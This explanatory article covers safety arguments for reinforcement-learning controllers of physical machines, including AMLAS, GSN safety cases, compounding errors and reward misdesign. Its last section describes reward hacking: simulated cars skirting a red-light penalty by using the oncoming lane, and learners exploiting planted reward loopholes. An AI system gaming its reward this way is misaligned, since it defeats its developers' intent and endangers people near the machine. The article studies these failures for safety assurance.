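# Safety arguments for reinforcement-learning controllers in physical systems

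## What is a reinforcement-learning controller, and what is a safety case for one?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. A reinforcement-learning controller, or learned controller, is a program of this kind that operates a physical machine such as a vehicle, an aircraft or a chemical plant. It repeatedly reads the sensors and sends commands to motors or valves, using a rule learned in training rather than written by an engineer.

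A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require one, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who wants to run a learned controller where its failures could hurt people needs the same kind of argument, but for a control rule that was learned in training rather than written by a person.

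### The feedback loop

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses a small delivery vehicle as its example. The vehicle steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds, and it must carry goods to a destination across an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The zones stand for anything that could spoil the cargo, such as radiation or magnetism. Sixteen range sensors, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, detect the destination, sixteen more detect unsafe zones, and another sixteen detect obstacles. At each time step the controller receives these 48 readings and returns a speed between −1 and 1 for each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses one per step whatever it does.

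At each step $t$, the controller receives sensor readings of the machine's state $s_t$ and outputs an action $a_t$, here the pair of wheel speeds. The vehicle then moves into a new state $s_{t+1}$. During training, a formula called the reward function gives the step a numerical score $r_{t+1}$, which for the vehicle is mainly the distance gained towards the destination. The cycle repeats with new sensor readings until the episode (one complete run of the task) ends.

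The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), written

$$(S, A, P, R, \gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real sensors seldom measure the complete state. For example, the vehicle's 48 readings do not include its energy level, so the controller outputs the same speeds for the same readings whether the vehicle has 200 units of energy left or five.

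A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that training produces:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{the probability of taking action } a \text{ in state } s.$$

Some policies give a single action for each state, which can be written $a = \mu(s)$. In most current controllers the policy is a neural network, and an engineer cannot determine its behaviour by inspecting its weights.

Training tries to make the total reward large, rather than the reward of any one step. That total is the return:

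$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount makes distant rewards and penalties count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward or penalty 250 steps from now, when the vehicle's energy runs out, counts for about 8% of what it would now.

A value function is the expected return from a given starting point:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a].$$

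$V^\pi(s)$ measures how well the policy $\pi$ does on average starting from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ measures the same thing when the controller first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, sets out these usual definitions at length. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Because these values are averages, a policy with a high value can still have a rare and very bad outcome, which matters for safety.

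One common response is the constrained MDP, which keeps a separate account of harm. Each step also incurs a cost $c_t$, and the policy must maximise the expected return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the permitted expected total. This limit is an average too. If every step in an unsafe zone cost 1 and $d$ were 20, the vehicle could spend 60 steps in the zones on one mission in four and none on the rest, and comply with room to spare.

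Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A simple recipe for a short list of actions is to take the best-looking one most of the time and a random one with a small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a Q(s_t,a) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \text{a random action} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

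For continuous commands such as wheel speeds, developers usually add random noise instead, giving $a_t = \mu(s_t) + \text{noise}$. This exploration keeps the learner from repeating the first tolerable behaviour it finds, but it also means the learner will sometimes drive into the obstacle and learn from the penalty.

### From simulator to machine

Mainly for this reason, and because training takes a very large number of steps, developers usually train a controller for a physical machine in a simulator first. They run many episodes while a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights towards actions with a higher estimated return. In the vehicle's case, each training episode begins with the vehicle, destination, zones and obstacle in random places, and ends when the vehicle arrives or collides, or after 500 steps. Once the results look good enough, the developers stop training and copy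 the frozen policy, a fixed function that no longer changes or explores, to the machine's computer.

The machine will not behave exactly as the simulator did, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that simulators handle some effects badly, such as friction that changes as parts wear and stray reflections that confuse a laser range-finder. Developers may close some of the gap with further training on the hardware, but the controller then has to explore again, and this time it could damage a real machine. Imrie and colleagues' vehicle exists only in simulation, and they name a physical robot as future work.

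In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image recognition, developers collect a set of examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, such as road photographs with their correct labels. They then search for a function $h$ that gives nearly the right $y$ for each $x$, including for photographs outside the set. The label given to one photograph has no effect on what the next photograph shows. A controller trained by RL receives a score instead of correct answers. Its actions also affect which states it meets next, so the data it learns from change as its policy changes.

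### Hazards and requirements

A hazard is a system state or condition that can lead to harm. Safety engineers look for hazards in the whole system, because whether a wheel speed is safe depends on what the vehicle is carrying and who is nearby. They then work out how the component could contribute to each hazard, and use this to set the component's safety requirements.

For the delivery vehicle Imrie and colleagues used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured review in which a team asks how each part of a system might depart from its intended behaviour. It led them to conclude that about 20 time steps inside unsafe zones, added up over a mission, put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter for a second reason: somebody has to retrieve a damaged vehicle, and that is risky for the person who does it. The three requirements are these:

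- SR1: the vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: the vehicle spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: the probability that the vehicle collides with the obstacle on a mission is at most 0.1.

SR3 is worded unclearly, but the property that the verification team later checks shows that the limit is 0.1. SR2 doesn't specify a probability, so read literally, it must hold on every mission, which is far harder to demonstrate than an average.

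These limits are loose. A fleet that ran 100 missions a day could fail to deliver 40 times, ten of them because of collisions, and still meet SR1 and SR3. Imrie and colleagues attribute the 60% to domain knowledge and give no derivation for the 0.1. A real project would need to derive both numbers. Hawkins and colleagues say such thresholds can come from the performance of an existing system, established standards, or the judgement of people who know the setting.

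### Writing the argument down

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim that is either true or false. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller claims together support a larger one, and a circle holds a solution, which is a reference to evidence. Side elements record context and assumptions. The arrows between elements may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

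A fragment for the delivery vehicle, in text form, might look like this:

```
Goal G1: The controller meets its safety requirements in the delivery area
 |   Context C1:    description of the area, its zones and obstacle
 |   Assumption A1: SR1-SR3 are the right requirements
 |
 Strategy S1: Argue over each requirement, then over the simulator
   |
   +- Goal G2: The vehicle arrives with energy left (SR1)
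   |     Solution Sn1: arrival rate over independent test missions
   |
   +- Goal G3: The vehicle stays within 20 steps in unsafe zones (SR2)
   |     Solution Sn2: time in zones, mission by mission
   |
   +- Goal G4: The vehicle rarely collides with the obstacle (SR3)
   |     Solution Sn3: collision rate over the same missions
   |
   +- Goal G5: The simulator matches the real vehicle closely enough
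         (undeveloped)
```

The tree represents the claim that if G2 to G5 are all true, then G1 is true. A reader who doubts G1 can use it to find the exact step to dispute. G5 is the obvious one, because every solution above it comes from simulated missions and nothing yet supports the claim that simulated missions are informative. GSN marks an unsupported claim like this with a hollow diamond under the box. A1 is weak in a different way, because an assumption in GSN is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The notation makes an argument easier to inspect but, as SCSC warns, does not make it sound.

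### The six stages of AMLAS

A tree of this kind does not specify what evidence a machine-learning component needs or when to gather it. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues published York's method for deciding both, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It divides the work into six stages, each with a GSN pattern that developers fill in with their own evidence. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a car's stop-sign detector.

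1. Scoping must show which system safety requirements fall to the component, and in what system and environment. The detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, among other duties.
2. Requirements assurance must show that the targets for the model are a faithful translation of those duties. Here the developers set a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure, and the detector has to keep to it in rain, fog, glare and poor light.
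3. Data management must show that the data for training, testing and verification are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to build and check such a model. A set of German photographs, for instance, needs a search for signs that do not exist on British roads.
4. Model learning must show that the developers chose and trained the model sensibly, and that it meets its targets on test data kept out of training.
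5. Verification must show that the model also meets its targets on data that the developers have never seen, or by mathematical proof where that is possible. The verification team picks hard cases on purpose and might thicken the fog until the detector fails.
6. Deployment must show that the requirements still hold once the model runs inside the real system, on the real computer, with monitoring for conditions outside its design.

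A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The stages do not cover everything. The guidance requires evidence that the test platform is representative of the operational one (the counterpart of G5 above) but does not develop that claim. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given, as A1 does, and leaves their defence to the safety case for the whole system.

York built *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) around supervised learning done before deployment. The worked examples on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's AMLAS page are a satellite system that detects wildfires, an emergency brake that responds to pedestrians, and the AI Clinician, which suggests drug and fluid doses for sepsis. The AI Clinician uses RL, but it advises clinicians rather than controlling a machine in a closed loop. In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues thought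 that RL might also benefit from the guidance, particularly from its treatment of requirements and data. Four years later Paterson and colleagues still listed RL among the extensions to be done. Imrie and colleagues attempted this extension, called AMLAS-RL, and found that the data sets at the centre of stage 3 did not carry over directly.

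## Why do assurance methods for supervised learning fit these controllers poorly?

The data sets that AMLAS calls for suit a stop-sign detector, which meets three conditions that a controller trained by RL does not. People can say what the right answer is for each photograph, the photographs exist before the detector does, and new photographs of the same roads will resemble the old ones.

### No correct action for each state

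Hawkins and colleagues treat label quality as a safety matter. They cite a medical model that made 30% fewer errors after three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. Adjudication works only if a correct label exists and experts can determine it.

When the obstacle is straight ahead, the delivery vehicle can pass it on the left or the right, but the average of the two commands drives the vehicle into it. Whether a pair of wheel speeds is good also depends on what the controller does afterwards, which is why the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ includes the policy $\pi$. An optimal policy would supply the missing labels, but finding one is the purpose of training. The reward cannot replace these labels because it scores only the action the controller took.

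For these reasons Imrie and colleagues argue that engineers should judge sequences of steps rather than single pairs of state and action. Testers can still look for single pairs that are plainly wrong, such as full speed towards an obstacle within braking distance. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes both kinds of check. An applicant would show that the policy takes no forbidden action in the states it commonly encounters, and would also analyse sequences of actions, because a policy may pass through a temporarily bad state to reach a good one. A policy can pass the first check and fail the second if a series of permitted actions leads to danger.

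### Data that depend on the policy

Because a controller's data change with its policy, test runs of an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a 2015 paper on a widely used training method, puts a number on the effect. Let $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, and let the advantage $A_\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ be how much better action $a$ is than what $\pi$ does on average. The expected return $\eta$ of a new policy $\tilde\pi$ is then

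$$\eta(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\tilde\pi}(s) \sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a).$$

Developers who have only runs of the old policy know $\rho_\pi$ and not $\rho_{\tilde\pi}$. If they use the old visits in place of the new ones, they get an estimate $L$. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge L - \frac{4 A_{\max}\, \gamma\, \alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

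where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value and $\alpha$ is the largest difference in any state between the action probabilities of the two policies.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $A_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the policies differ by at most one percentage point in any state, and the penalty is about 4. The largest improvement that the old runs could indicate is $2 \alpha A_{\max}/(1-\gamma) = 2$, so they can't even establish that the new policy is no worse. With a change ten times smaller, the penalty falls to 0.04 against a possible improvement of 0.2, and the old runs become useful again. The penalty is a worst case. Schulman and colleagues found that their algorithm, which takes much larger steps than the theory allows, still tends to improve the return each time, but a tendency to improve an average return is weak support for a safety claim.

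A developer who retrains a stop-sign detector can test it on the old photographs, but a developer who retrains a controller has to run the missions again. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace AMLAS's three data sets with plans for training, testing and verification. They leave one difficulty for future work. Developers write the reward function in stage 4, but it influences where the policy explores, and therefore the balance and completeness of the data, which stage 3 was supposed to settle.

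### Held-out data and closed-loop driving

Self-driving research provides the clearest evidence that a model can score well on held-out data and still be a bad controller. Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model sees recorded frames and proposes a steering command or path, which a program scores, for example by comparing it with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its commands affect what it sees next.

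*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error on recorded data could differ greatly in how well they drove. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives a correlation of only 0.39 between mean squared error and closed-loop success, though the correlation exceeded 0.6 for three other error measures. Error on recorded data can therefore help a developer choose between models, but it is poor evidence that any one of them drives safely.

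More capable models still do much worse in closed loop than on recorded drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading driving models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. Four of the six also had scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark built from recorded drives, where 86–95% of their planned turns succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models passed 36% of turns on average, and the best passed 68%. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. The NAVSIM test drives were absent from training, as good practice requires, but they contained only states that a human driver had reached or come close to.

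The experiments also show that small departures can cause failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, in the direction each model handled worse, made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it had otherwise passed. In 71 failed turns, the team then rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, which had a median of under 2 degrees. With this correction, 36 of the turns passed, compared with 3 when the team applied the same angle in a random direction. One model planned a path more than a metre from the human's in 2–3% of junction frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it started from positions reached by its own driving.

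These are simulator results, and most models did better on the simulator that their developers had worked with, so unfamiliar scenes account for some of the failures. Most of the models also learned largely by copying human drivers. The lesson for RL is that test states from another driver provide little evidence about what happens in the states a controller reaches by itself.

### Requirements on whole runs

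Hawkins and colleagues turn the requirements for a whole system into measurable requirements on single model outputs. For example, if a car must notice pedestrians at a crossing, its model must place a given feature within 5 pixels of its true position in each frame. A tester can check this frame by frame, without a car.

SR2, the limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones, has no such translation. If $U$ is the set of states inside a zone, the requirement for a run of $T$ steps is

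$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in U] \le 20,$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a step inside a zone and 0 otherwise. A step in a zone is acceptable or a violation depending on how many came before it. The vehicle's 48 sensor readings don't include that count, so the controller has no way of knowing that it has reached 19. SR1 and SR3 also describe complete missions, because each limits the probability of an outcome that can arise from any combination of steps.

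Imrie and colleagues gave the controller complete control of the vehicle, so they passed all three system requirements to it unchanged and called the overlap "absolute". With partial control, the controller's requirements would differ from the system's. If a policy only steered a car and another system braked, either could cause a collision, and engineers would have to divide the collision requirement between them.

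The controller's requirement nearly coincides with the system's, which has one advantage. Hawkins and colleagues observe that developers generally can't measure risk on a model directly, so they use stand-ins such as the number of correct detections. A collision rate can be measured directly. But a neural network has a collision rate only in combination with particular motors, wheels, sensors and surroundings. A worn wheel could put the vehicle in breach of SR3 even if the network's weights stayed the same. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a policy indirectly learns the performance limits of the machine it trained with, and that it will perform worse if the machine responds more slowly in service. Evidence that the controller meets its requirement therefore has to cover the rest of the machine.

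### How errors compound

Suppose that a controller makes a mistake with probability $p = 0.001$ at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

If a controller is 99.9% accurate at each step and its mistakes are independent, it has a 22% chance of making at least one mistake over the delivery vehicle's 250 steps. If every mistake caused a collision, the vehicle would need an error rate of about 0.0004 per step to meet the 10% limit in SR3. An accuracy of 99.9% would be excellent in many image-recognition tasks, but it would not meet that limit.

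This sum applies to any repeated decision, including those of a stop-sign detector. In control, one mistake can also lead to others. Over 1,000 steps, a controller with $p = 0.001$ has on average one bad step if the machine recovers at once from each mistake, but about 368 if the first mistake makes every later step bad.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this possibility for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $p$ now be the learner's error rate in the states that the expert visits. Then

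$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 p,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. The square comes from two factors of $T$: a first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, and it can then put the learner in unfamiliar states for up to $T$ more. With $p = 0.00001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound allows 10 extra bad steps, whereas mistakes without consequences would add 0.01. With $p = 0.001$ it allows 1,000, which is the whole run and so no guarantee at all.

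The bound is tight, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain, meaning that problems exist where the cost really does grow with the square of the horizon. They also give a better bound for a learner whose error rate $p$ holds in the states that it visits itself:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,p.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In open space the expert could soon put the delivery vehicle back on course, so $u$ is small. Next to the obstacle, one wrong action may end the mission, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

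Their training method, DAgger, is meant to achieve this better bound. The developers run the current policy, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. Gao and colleagues applied it to a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised the pass rate to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%. When they left out the examples from the policy's own states, the pass rate fell by 9 points in that simulator and by 14 and 15 points in the other two. Even with those examples, the policy failed between a quarter and a half of the turns.

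Later theory improves on the quadratic result in some settings and worsens it in others. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can beat quadratic growth without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that with a different training loss, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the guarantee need not get worse as the task gets longer. That analysis suits discrete actions better than continuous ones such as wheel speeds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system where disturbances die away by themselves. This result applies to smooth policies with little or no randomness. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the exponential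 growth, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can too.

These theorems compare a learner with the expert it copied. A controller trained by RL in a simulator has no such expert, so the theorems don't show that its errors grow with the square of the horizon. It trains in states that its own actions lead to, so it practices recovering from its own mistakes, or at least from those it made during exploration.

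The theorems are relevant when the training data or the evidence come from states that some other policy reached. Simchowitz and colleagues include offline RL, which learns from a fixed log without further interaction. AutoVLA, one of the six models that Gao and colleagues tested, was fine-tuned by RL on recorded states and passed between 13% and 42% of turns, depending on the simulator. Developers who test one version of a policy and install another have a similar problem, because the penalty that Schulman and colleagues derived also grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving from simulator to hardware can also put a policy in states it never encountered in training. In these cases, a safety argument needs evidence that the machine can recover from an error, as well as a low error rate per step.

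### Adaptive and frozen policies

Researchers disagree about how much of the older approach to safety still applies to these controllers. Imrie and colleagues keep the six AMLAS stages and mainly change what goes into them. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) argue for a different notion of safety. Habli later co-wrote AMLAS, so the two positions come from overlapping groups at York.

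Bragg and Habli consider a program whose decisions may change as it continues to learn. Conventional safety engineering, which they call Safety-I, predicts how a system could fail and imposes constraints to prevent it. They think that nobody can foresee all the failures of a system that keeps adapting, so constraints set at design time can't assure its safety throughout its life. They therefore use Safety-II, which treats safety as the system's ability to cope with situations that nobody predicted. Their safety argument is about whether the system can reconfigure itself safely or fall back to a safe state.

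The disagreement depends largely on whether the policy keeps learning in service. Imrie and colleagues' developers train the policy, verify it and then deploy it, with no step for learning afterwards. Bragg and Habli themselves allow that some analysis before deployment might be possible if developers limit the learning. Freezing the policy is the strictest such limit, and it removes some of the difficulties:

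| Difficulty | Policy that keeps learning | Frozen policy |
|---|---|---|
| No correct action for each state | Remains | Remains |
| Data depend on the policy | Each update makes earlier runs less informative | Runs of the installed version stay valid while the machine and its surroundings stay the same |
| Requirements cover whole runs | Remains, and the probabilities shift as the policy changes | Remains, but repeated missions can estimate fixed probabilities |
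| Errors compound within a run | Remains | Remains |
| Exploration in service | The controller tries uncertain actions on the real machine | Disappears |
| Unforeseeable changes in behaviour | Come from both the policy and its surroundings | Come only from the surroundings |

Freezing the policy helps most with testing. If testers run many independent missions with the frozen policy, under conditions that match its use, they can apply ordinary statistics to the results, treating each mission like a photograph in a conventional test set. Showing that the conditions match is still hard, particularly when other vehicles or people react to the controller.

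Imrie and colleagues have the stronger case for a frozen policy, because a method that fixes the claims and gathers evidence before deployment can work if the evidence consists of complete runs. But they don't answer Bragg and Habli's objection for a controller that keeps learning. Several of Bragg and Habli's other concerns apply to both kinds of controller, such as choosing the reward and cost, deciding when to fall back to a safe state, and explaining the controller's choices.

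Freezing a controller also has drawbacks. Bragg and Habli warn that limits on learning may stop a system from finding the safest course of action, and a frozen controller can't adjust to a worn brake. Its owners can retrain it, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that retraining may produce effectively a new model. Under their proposal, any change to a controller in the most safety-critical class, even extra training for a new situation, would require recertifying it from the start.

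## How can a reward function create a hazard?

A frozen controller keeps the behaviour that earned reward in training, including behaviour its developers did not want. The reward function can lead to unwanted behaviour in three ways. It may omit a hazard, so training does not teach the policy to avoid it. It may include the hazard but weigh it too lightly against progress, so a dangerous policy outscores a safer one. Or it may measure the hazard in a way that lets a policy score well without behaving as intended, which is called reward hacking or reward gaming.

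### The delivery vehicle's reward

Imrie and colleagues reward their delivery vehicle for getting closer to its destination and subtract a cost for collisions and for time in unsafe zones:

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t.$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance to the destination at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets the number of points awarded per metre of progress. The paper calls $\beta$ a "discount factor" and gives no value for it.

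It also prints the cost $c_t$ as −10 for a collision and −0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone. The printed formula subtracts these negative costs, which adds points, so it rewards the vehicle for crashing. A vehicle that stayed in an unsafe zone for a full 500-step training episode would earn 50 points. The trained vehicle collided on only 7.56% of its test missions, so the software probably applies both costs as penalties and the mistake is only in the printed formula. A reviewer would still have to check the code to confirm this.

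### Hazards that the reward leaves out

Even with the sign corrected, the reward formula has no energy term. The vehicle's energy lasts 250 steps, but training episodes can last 500, so a vehicle that arrives at step 400 collects its full reward for progress in training but would run out of energy before arriving in service. Discounting favours early arrival but does not make step 250 a limit. Imrie and colleagues mention another possible omission. The vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

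A missing reward term is hard to notice because the usual statistics may improve without it. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk. For rough terrain he removed a penalty on turning the waist, because it came from the configuration of a different robot. The waist joint then sat at its 45° limit on every step. Yet this policy earned a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). An engineer looking only at these numbers would not have known that the joint was pressed against its stop. The evidence is one simulated robot in a single-author preprint, but the mechanism is general. If no reward term depends on a joint's position, side effects of the other terms determine that position.

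Developers sometimes leave a term out of the reward function on purpose. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving policy in simulated traffic where copies of the policy drove the other moving cars. They used a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run the policy on a real car. The map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so they set no penalty for crossing a stop line. When they tested the policy in the driving simulator CARLA, it often ran stop signs. They watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% there was no other vehicle to give way to, and in 24% the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The omission suits a city where most of these signs are yield signs, so a safety case would have to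 record it as a limit on the operational domain.

### Hazards with the wrong weight

To see what the delivery vehicle's weights imply, suppose that its destination is 3 metres away and that any crash happens halfway. Ignore discounting and the unsafe zones for now. A successful trip scores $3\beta$, a crash scores $1.5\beta - 10$, and standing still scores 0. A policy that crashes with probability $p$ has the same expected return as standing still when

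$$(1-p)\,3\beta + p\,(1.5\beta - 10) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{3\beta}{1.5\beta + 10}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this gives a break-even crash rate of 26%, so a policy that crashes on a quarter of its missions outscores one that never moves. SR3 allows 10%, and the break-even rate is that low only if $\beta$ is below about 0.35. If $\beta$ is above about 6.7, even a policy that always crashes halfway outscores one that never moves. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a trip of 89 steps (the average for successful test missions), discounting only changes the 26% to 28% and the 0.35 to 0.33.

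A collision loses the vehicle as many points as it earns over $10/\beta$ metres, so the break-even rate is one collision per $10/\beta$ metres, however long the trip. But SR3 limits collisions per mission. On 6-metre trips, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.18 to meet the same 10% limit, so a value that suits short trips allows too many collisions on long ones.

Lowering $\beta$ to 0.35 would create a new problem. A 3-metre trip would earn 1.05 points, but the test missions averaged about 16 steps in unsafe zones, which lose 1.6 points. A collision-free trip with that many steps in the zones would score worse than standing still outside them, even though SR2 permits up to 20. The developers would also have to reduce the zone penalty to about 0.05 and then repeat the calculation for both hazards together.

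The break-even point shows how dangerous a policy can be before the reward function favours not driving at all. It does not predict how often the trained vehicle will crash. A policy that crashes less still scores better, and the vehicle met SR3 in its tests.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised this kind of test and applied it to published research on RL for driving. They examined 19 papers and studied ten in detail, usually writing to the authors for missing information. They could calculate scores for nine of the ten. Seven of those nine reward functions give a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway to its destination than to leaving the car parked.

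For all nine reward functions, the team also calculated how many kilometres a car must drive per collision before driving scores better than staying parked. Even the strictest one favoured driving when the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. That estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing game, which should not have to meet road-safety standards.

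More recent rewards can have the same property. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these amounts count and a parked car scores zero, attempting a trip scores higher on average than staying parked until the chance of hitting a pedestrian reaches 62.5%. The reward alone would not prevent such driving, though a separate limit on risk could.

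One argument for lenient penalties is that a policy crashes often early in training, so a realistic penalty may teach it that staying parked is best. Bragg and Habli similarly argue that an over-protective choice of reward and cost could remove much of the benefit of using RL. Knox and colleagues respond that developers can start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The lenient penalty helps the policy learn without defining what counts as good driving. But a safety case would need evidence that training continued for long enough at the final value.

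### Rewards that a policy can game

Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which a vehicle drives in circles and collects a reward for progress on every lap. The delivery vehicle's reward mostly avoids this because the vehicle loses points for moving away from its destination. Without discounting, a full circle earns a total of zero.

Sisask and colleagues found a less obvious loophole. They represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the car for touching it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane, driving around the end of the line and entering the junction on red. Gigaflow, an earlier system that as far as they know had a very similar reward, rarely ran red lights. A reward can therefore contain a loophole without every training run producing a controller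 that exploits it.

A learner may also find a loophole late in training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes simulated control tasks with deliberately planted loopholes. In one, a robot arm could tamper with its reward by staying in a particular region, a loophole it was very unlikely to discover through random movement. The learner consistently found it once the arm's target happened to lie in that region. In another task, a simulated sensor fault gave a bonus for hard contact at high speed, and the learner ended with a lower true score than one trained without the bonus. These loopholes were artificial, but a reward function that looked sound for most of training could fail in the same way after one unusual episode.

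Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, which captures what people want, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy, which is the reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

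$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and the proxy is safe to optimise in the strict sense that a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one, although it scores some of them equally. For this robot,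 leaving rooms out of the proxy cannot cause a reversal as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single included room.

The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0, but the owner values the second more, 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness.

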